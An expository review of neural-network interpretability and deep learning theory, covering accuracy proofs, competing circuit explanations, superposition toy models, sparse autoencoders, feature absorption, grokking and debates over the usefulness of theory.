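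A correct explanation of a network can still yield a weak guarantee, which is why the Alignment Research Center (ARC) objects to proofs. A proof must allow for the worst case in everything it leaves out. Suppose it ignores fifty small interactions, each of which can change a score by at most 0.1. In the worst case they all push the same way and change it by 5. If their directions are unrelated, they will typically change it by about 0.1 × √50, or 0.7. When the right answer leads by 3, the network will almost always be right, but the proof cannot guarantee it. Gross and colleagues identified the build-up of such errors as a key problem, and ARC, which supported their work, concluded that provable guarantees are unworkable for large networks. ARC (2024) also estimated the accuracy of a one-layer transformer that does the same task. Because it estimated the errors instead of bounding them, its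 result was much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' bounds were.

For the group networks, near-symmetry makes a shorter proof possible. If the symmetry were exact, one could check a single pair of rearrangements and know the result for all 14,400 pairs. Because it is only approximate, the proof must also bound the departures from symmetry. For networks trained on rearrangements of five objects, Wu and colleagues' proof ran about three times as fast as brute force and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. They could not get any useful guarantee faster than brute force from the earlier accounts alone, which is good evidence that their account adds something. But for more than half the networks, which had the same architecture and task, the best available explanation did not yield the 95% guarantee.

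### Many explanations for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) examined whether careful testing would eventually settle these disputes by leaving a single explanation. They trained networks on Boolean functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The networks were small enough that the researchers could list and test every candidate explanation.

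They followed two common strategies. One is to look for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour with the rest removed, and then interpret it. The other is to start with a candidate algorithm and look for places in the network that behave like its steps, even when someone intervenes on them. Neither strategy led to a unique answer. Several circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. Several algorithms matched the same network, and one algorithm could match it in several places.

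A network with four hidden units shows how this can happen. Let the inputs A and B be 0 or 1, and let the output be

½[ReLU(A + B) − 2ReLU(A + B − 1)] + ½[ReLU(A − B) + ReLU(B − A)]

The network answers "true" if this is above ¼. With the second bracket deleted, the rest still computes XOR without a mistake, and appears to do so by working out "A or B, but not both". With the first bracket deleted instead, the network again makes no mistakes, but appears to work out "A without B, or B without A". Each circuit gets a perfect score on the usual test, so someone who found only one of them would have no sign that anything was missing.

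The first circuit also has more than one interpretation. Its first unit takes the values 0, 1 and 2, so we can describe it as "A or B" or as a count of the true inputs. Both descriptions fit everything the unit does on these inputs.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues themselves reply pragmatically that if people want explanations in order to predict a network and change its behaviour, any explanation that lets them do so may be good enough. They add that the field may need stricter criteria if the goal is to know how the network really works.

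The stricter standards remove some of the ambiguity. A proof about the four-unit network has to account for both brackets, because both contribute to the output, and so does a deductive estimate. The correct account is that the network runs both methods and averages them, much as some of Zhong's networks ran several copies of theirs. But neither standard chooses between "A or B" and "a count". Surprise accounting does not need to, since its only criterion is whether the total is as low as possible, and two explanations may have the same total.

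Other researchers look for the level of description at which competing explanations agree. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a universal abstract algorithm for modular addition in neural networks* (2025) that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one more abstract method. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes an algorithm to estimate whether two networks share an interpretation without first finding out what it is, and demonstrates it on toy models and pre-trained language models. Such work may show that some apparent conflicts are only differences in wording. But a description can be too abstract, because at the most abstract level all networks that add correctly do the same thing.

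Researchers often choose between candidate circuits using a faithfulness score, which measures how closely a circuit reproduces the full network's outputs. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tests whether the better of two circuits gets the higher score. It finds that frequent errors sometimes matter little, because the two circuits may be nearly tied, but that even a score that is rarely wrong can sometimes rank a much worse circuit higher.

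Whether uniqueness matters seems to depend on how the explanation will be used. In the four-unit network, both circuits predict the right answer for every input of zeros and ones. If both inputs are ½, the first circuit gives "true" and the second gives "false". The whole network gives "true", so someone who had found only the second circuit would predict the wrong output.

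## Which lessons from toy models have held in large networks?

Several lessons about training have carried over to larger networks. The stability limit of a quadratic loss, 2/η for learning rate η, also appears in small transformers, and μP, which a linear toy model can motivate, worked for a language model with 6.7 billion weights. Diaz-Rodriguez describes two more lessons that held in image classifiers. In linear models, gradient descent on a logistic loss slowly turns towards the dividing line that leaves the widest gap between two classes. Lyu and Li reported in 2020 that the gap also keeps growing in nonlinear networks after they have fitted every training image. A linearised network should also match the real one early in training, more closely if the network is wide, and Lee and others confirmed this for convolutional networks in 2019.

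The best-known lesson about what a trained network contains comes from a toy model of superposition, and its record is more mixed.

### Two features in one number

Researchers who inspect networks often find polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) studied the hypothesis that this happens because networks store more features than they have neurons. A feature here is a property of the input, such as the presence of a dog's floppy ear, that the network represents as a direction in its activation space. A layer of m units has room for only m perpendicular directions. Storing more than m features, which is called superposition, therefore makes some of their directions overlap.

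Their toy network receives a list x of n feature values. Each value is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, fewer than n, and then tries to restore it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction that stores feature i. The loss is the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over all features, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

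With two features and one hidden number, we can work out by hand when superposition lowers the loss. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active, and let both features be equally important. The network could store only the first feature and always guess the average, p/2, for the second, which would give an expected loss of p/3 − p²/4. Or it could store the difference h = x₁ − x₂ and recover the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only one feature is active, both outputs are exact. If both are active, they partly cancel and each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values, which gives an expected loss of p²/3.

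| Probability that a feature is active | Loss, one feature stored | Loss, both features share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.000033 |

Sharing is better whenever p is below 4/7. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, sharing is better only when p is below 0.16. Elhage and colleagues trained networks across a range of sparsities and importances, and found similarly sharp boundaries, which they call a phase change, between ignoring the extra feature, storing it in superposition and dedicating the dimension to it.

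The ReLU is essential. Without it, the network would reconstruct the list (1, 0) as (1, −1), with a large error in the second entry. A linear network therefore never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions, and it keeps only the most important ones.

In larger versions of the toy model, the features are arranged in regular shapes. Given five features of decreasing importance and two dimensions, the network stores only the two most important when the features are always active. At 80% sparsity, it stores four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stores all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72° apart, so a feature with value 1 adds cos 72°, about 0.31, to each neighbour's output. A negative bias can remove this interference, but it also reduces the active feature's own output.

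Elhage and colleagues suspected that some of this geometry was "too elegant to be true" and partly specific to the toy model. They wrote that it was very unclear which results would generalise to real networks.

### Do large networks use superposition?

Nobody has a list of a language model's features, so nobody can count them and compare the number with the model's width. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that polysemantic neurons are weak evidence of superposition. If a network stores its features in perpendicular directions that do not line up with its neurons, each neuron will respond to several features even though none of the features overlap.

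People also find patterns too easily. Bolukbasi and others showed annotators sets of sentences that most strongly activated directions in the language model BERT. The annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets for the model's own coordinates, 82% of those for random directions, and 14% of sets of random sentences.

Quantitative predictions are a better test. If a network stores far more features than it has dimensions, and their directions are spread out roughly at random, the squared overlap between two of them averages 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions. Errors from interference should therefore halve when m doubles. Yizhou Liu and others reported in 2025 that the losses of open language models fit this relationship. But they treated each token, or piece of a word, as one feature and measured overlap only in the output layer, so the fit is little evidence about the intermediate layers.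 Another theory of scaling might predict the same relationship.

The toy model also suggested a cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. A small push along many overlapping directions can add up to a large error in one output. In the toy model, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. Stevinson and others later found that none of 1,000 attacks on a small synthetic classifier succeeded once its hidden layer was wide enough to give each class its own perpendicular direction. In image transformers, they found only correlations between attacks and overlap. Elhage and colleagues also predicted less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their units on each input, but Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction.

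Superposition therefore remains a good how-possibly explanation of polysemantic neurons. It probably explains some of the polysemanticity in large networks, but nobody has measured how much.

### From a toy to a tool

If each activation vector h is a sum of a few feature directions, a second network might be able to find those directions. A sparse autoencoder tries to do this. In its basic form, it computes

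z = ReLU(Vh + c)

ĥ = Σ zⱼdⱼ + b

and trains V, c, b and the directions dⱼ to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction of h, and the second keeps most of the z's at zero. The z's are called latents, and there are often 16 to 64 times as many of them as dimensions in h. Researchers look at the texts that most activate a latent and try to name what it responds to.

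Sparse coding is older than the toy model. Neuroscientists used it to analyse images in 1996, and Arora and others used it in 2018 to separate the meanings of ambiguous words. The toy model gave people a reason to expect that the same method would work on the activations of language models.

Templeton and others at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders with up to 33.5 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. Some latents responded to deception, power-seeking or security flaws in code, and fixing these latents at high values changed the model's output in the expected way. The published examples are selected successes, though, and the researchers tuned the strength of each change by hand.

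Marks and others report a more controlled success. They trained a classifier to predict people's professions from data in which gender predicted profession perfectly, so it could rely on gender. They identified 67 latents that influenced its answer, and a person switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy for the group it classified least accurately rose from 24.4% to 76.0%. Switching off the same number of random latents made no difference. The method needed someone who knew that gender was the misleading cue, but it didn't need examples in which gender failed to predict profession.

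When a concept is known in advance, simpler methods usually detect and steer it better than sparse autoencoders. Wu and others compared ways of detecting and steering 500 concepts in two language models. Several methods that learned from labelled examples detected the concepts better than sparse autoencoders. For steering, on a scale from 0 to 2, writing an instruction in the prompt scored 0.894, adding the average difference between activations with and without the concept scored 0.239, and sparse autoencoders scored 0.165. Kantamneni and others tested sparse autoencoders in conditions that should have favoured them, such as little data or wrong labels, but on average they still performed worse than logistic regression, a standard linear classifier.

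Some of the failure came from choosing the wrong latents. When Jørgensen and Hansen selected latents using labelled examples, steering worked almost as well as a standard fine-tuning method, though still worse than prompting. The main remaining argument for sparse autoencoders is that they can suggest concepts nobody thought to look for. Shi and colleagues point out that these comparisons did not measure that benefit.

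### Do the autoencoders find the right features?

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested this on artificial activations that fit the superposition hypothesis exactly. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation a sum of about 20 of them. They gave the autoencoders the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity, and counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

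When all features were equally common, three of four leading designs reproduced about 67% of the variation in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, one of the three, recovered 3 of 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%. TopK is closely related to BatchTopK, but it allows a fixed number of active latents for every input, while BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch. When some features were much more common than others, as seems to happen in real models, TopK recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7–9%, mainly the most common features.

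An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong parts. Korznikov and colleagues checked whether the usual tests would reveal this in a real language model by training autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, with some of the autoencoders' components frozen at random values or forced to stay close to them.

| Test | Partly random autoencoder | Fully trained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
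| Variation reproduced | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of latents, judged automatically | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts from single latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

One of the random versions came from an earlier lesson about toy models. Korznikov and colleagues noticed that the latents' directions stayed near their starting values while the loss fell, and suspected lazy training. They therefore trained an autoencoder whose directions had to stay close to their random starting values, and it did nearly as well as one whose directions could change freely.

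These results count against the tests more than against the autoencoders. The random versions still had all their other components trained, and harder tests distinguish them from fully trained autoencoders. In GPT-2 small, an autoencoder with frozen directions was much worse than a fully trained one at controlling how the model picks out a name in a sentence. For transformers trained on chess games, Karvonen and others used autoencoder latents to reconstruct the board. The best autoencoders scored 0.85, compared with 0.01 when the transformer had random weights, so they had found something the transformer had learned. Linear classifiers trained to read the board from the transformer's activations scored 0.98.

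### Why the objective rewards a wrong answer

A toy model also explains one of the autoencoders' failures. Suppose one feature means "this word starts with S" and another means "this word is *short*", with perpendicular directions w₁ and w₂. The activation is w₁ for other S-words and w₁ + w₂ for *short*. An autoencoder that finds the true features needs both latents active on *short*, for a sparsity penalty of 2. But if it stores w₁ + w₂ as the second latent's direction, it can leave the first latent inactive and still reconstruct *short* perfectly, with a penalty of only 1.

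The training objective therefore favours an "S-word" latent that misses *short*. Chanin and others derived this effect, which they call absorption, and found this example of it in Gemma-2-2B. A latent that otherwise tracked words beginning with S did not activate on *short*. A latent specific to *short* carried the first-letter information, and removing it greatly weakened the model's preference for the right letter. Someone who read only the examples that most strongly activated the first latent would have no reason to suspect an exception.

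The toy model's lesson held in a language model, where the researchers found the same error and tested their explanation by intervening on the responsible latent. The two features in the toy model are perpendicular, so superposition doesn't cause the error. The hypothesis behind sparse autoencoders doesn't have to be true for them to be useful, and they can fail even if it is true.

Other toy models predict that a network's computations will be hard to trace. When features overlap, some of the apparent connections between them are useful to the network, while others are only by-products of the overlap, called "interference weights". In an informal note, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call this a central issue for explaining how a model works in general. They say that avoiding interference weights was their main reason for working on attribution graphs,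 which explain a model's response to one prompt at a time. The researchers who built such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku judged that they gained satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Grokking

Grokking has been harder to look for in large models because it is not obvious what would count as the same phenomenon. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI described it in *Grokking* (2022). They trained small transformers on half of the entries in a table for an operation such as division modulo 97, and tested them on the rest. The networks fit the training entries almost perfectly within 1,000 steps, but showed little sign of generalising before 100,000 steps and needed close to a million to get the rest of the table right. Penalising large weights made them generalise much sooner. As described earlier, the delay disappears in small networks when researchers scale down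 the output so that the network learns features from the start.

Language models usually see most of their pretraining text only once or a few times, unlike the model in the original grokking experiment, which spent a million steps on a small dataset it had already memorised. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025), Ziyue Li, Chenrui Fan and Tianyi Zhou looked for a similar effect in saved checkpoints of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with seven billion weights. They reported that scores on tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge kept improving after the loss on the corresponding training text had levelled off. This happened at different times for different kinds of text. Meanwhile, different examples began to take more similar routes through the model's experts, which they interpret as a change from memorising to generalising.

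The result is weaker than the title "grokking" suggests. In the toy model, the training and test questions come from the same table. In OLMoE, the tests are separate tasks, and the model was trained on new text throughout, so a score could improve because of that new text. Because the checkpoints came from a finished run, the researchers also could not change the training to see whether the delay would disappear. The general lesson that training loss can hide continued improvement seems to have carried over, but it is still unclear whether the mechanism has.

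### Simplified stand-ins that fail on new data

Research on superposition and grokking starts with a small network, but researchers also take trained networks and simplify them until they can understand them. Dan Friedman and colleagues tested this approach in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023). They trained transformers to predict sequences of balanced brackets and to complete computer code. They then simplified the networks' internal representations, for example by keeping only the few directions in which the representations varied most or by replacing similar vectors with a single one. They compared each simplified version with the original network on familiar data and on data that required generalisation, such as brackets nested more deeply than any in training.

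The stand-ins were consistently more faithful on familiar data than on new data. They sometimes failed where the original generalised, and sometimes generalised better than the original, which is just as misleading for predicting what the original will do.

For example, suppose a network uses one direction to record which bracket is open, and another that becomes active only when brackets are nested more than ten deep. If no training example goes that deep, the second direction never varies on the training data, and deleting it changes the network's output only on more deeply nested examples.

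Sparse autoencoders are simplified stand-ins too, and what they leave out can matter even on familiar data. When Marks and others removed the part of the activations that their autoencoders had failed to reconstruct, the removal severely disrupted the explanation they had built from the rest. Matching a model's ordinary behaviour is therefore a poor guide to whether an explanation will hold in the unusual cases that matter most for safety.

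### Has theory been useful?

These cases bear on a dispute that followed the paper by Simon and colleagues. The LessWrong reviewer thinks that theories of training have mostly explained known facts. They count rules for scaling hyperparameters as the main exception, but say that engineers could have found these by experiment or with a simple linear toy model. They argue that toy models of superposition have been more productive than all of deep learning theory, because at least one leading company uses variants of sparse autoencoders in production. They add that the more mathematical work on superposition was not the useful part.

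The reviewer is largely right about hyperparameters. A few lines of algebra for a network with linear hidden units show why the layers need different learning rates, but they can't show what happens in other architectures or which scalings are possible. The general analysis of infinitely wide networks showed that every scaling that neither blows up nor becomes trivial belongs to one of two classes, one in which features stay fixed and one in which they change. That result gave people a reason to trust the toy calculation outside the toy model.

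The claim about superposition is harder to accept as it stands. A company's use of a tool shows that someone there finds it worth using, but not that it works better than the alternatives, which mostly do better in published comparisons on known concepts. It is also hard to say how much the toy model contributed to a method based on sparse coding. The absorption result is better support for the reviewer's preference for simple models, because two features and a little arithmetic are enough to explain a flaw that can go unnoticed even when reconstruction is perfect.

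Simon and colleagues reply to sceptics that "local theories" of small parts of deep learning already help, even though nobody has a theory of a whole language model. Their examples include scaling laws, hyperparameter rules, new optimisers and methods of data attribution, which estimate how much each training example influenced an output. Some of these methods use the neural tangent kernel, so the linearised network has become a practical tool even though it models feature learning poorly.

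Their examples vary in how much theory they contain. Scaling laws are measured regularities that still need an explanation. Theory motivated some of the new optimisers, but Simon and colleagues list as an open question why optimisers such as Adam and Muon train language models better than plain stochastic gradient descent does. Theory can evidently lead to a method that works before anyone can explain why it works, which is useful but is not the understanding they promise in their title.

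### Is a theory of data the missing piece?

The commenter who called for a theory of data drew a different conclusion from theory's weak record, based on the no-free-lunch theorems. These imply that no learning method beats the others on average over all possible tasks, so if language models generalise, their training text must share some structure with the tasks they face later. Nobody can describe that structure precisely. Writing Ruby is obviously more like writing Python than like designing a jet turbine, but the commenter knew of no principled way to calculate this from the three tasks' loss functions.

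The reviewer answered that the same theorems make the learner just as important. A rock does not generalise, however much data it receives.

The artificial test of sparse autoencoders supports the view of Simon and colleagues that researchers need to understand both the data and the learner. With the TopK design and equally common features, recovery was 99.9%. It fell to 43% when Korznikov and colleagues changed only how common the features were, and to about 0.1% when they changed only the design, from TopK to BatchTopK. Knowing the data alone would not have been enough to predict the second drop. Grokking also depends on both, since its timing changes with the share of the table used for training and with the scale of the network's output.

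The commenter still has a point, because in practice researchers know much less about the features of natural language than about those of toy data. In the two-feature toy model, the same network should store one feature or two depending on how often they are active, and we can calculate the threshold because we chose the data. For natural language, researchers know some broad regularities, such as Zipf's law, by which word frequencies follow a power law, but they don't know how many features there are, how often each occurs or which ones occur together. They often estimate these properties with sparse autoencoders, which assume that features are sparse and can miss most of the rare ones even when that assumption is true.
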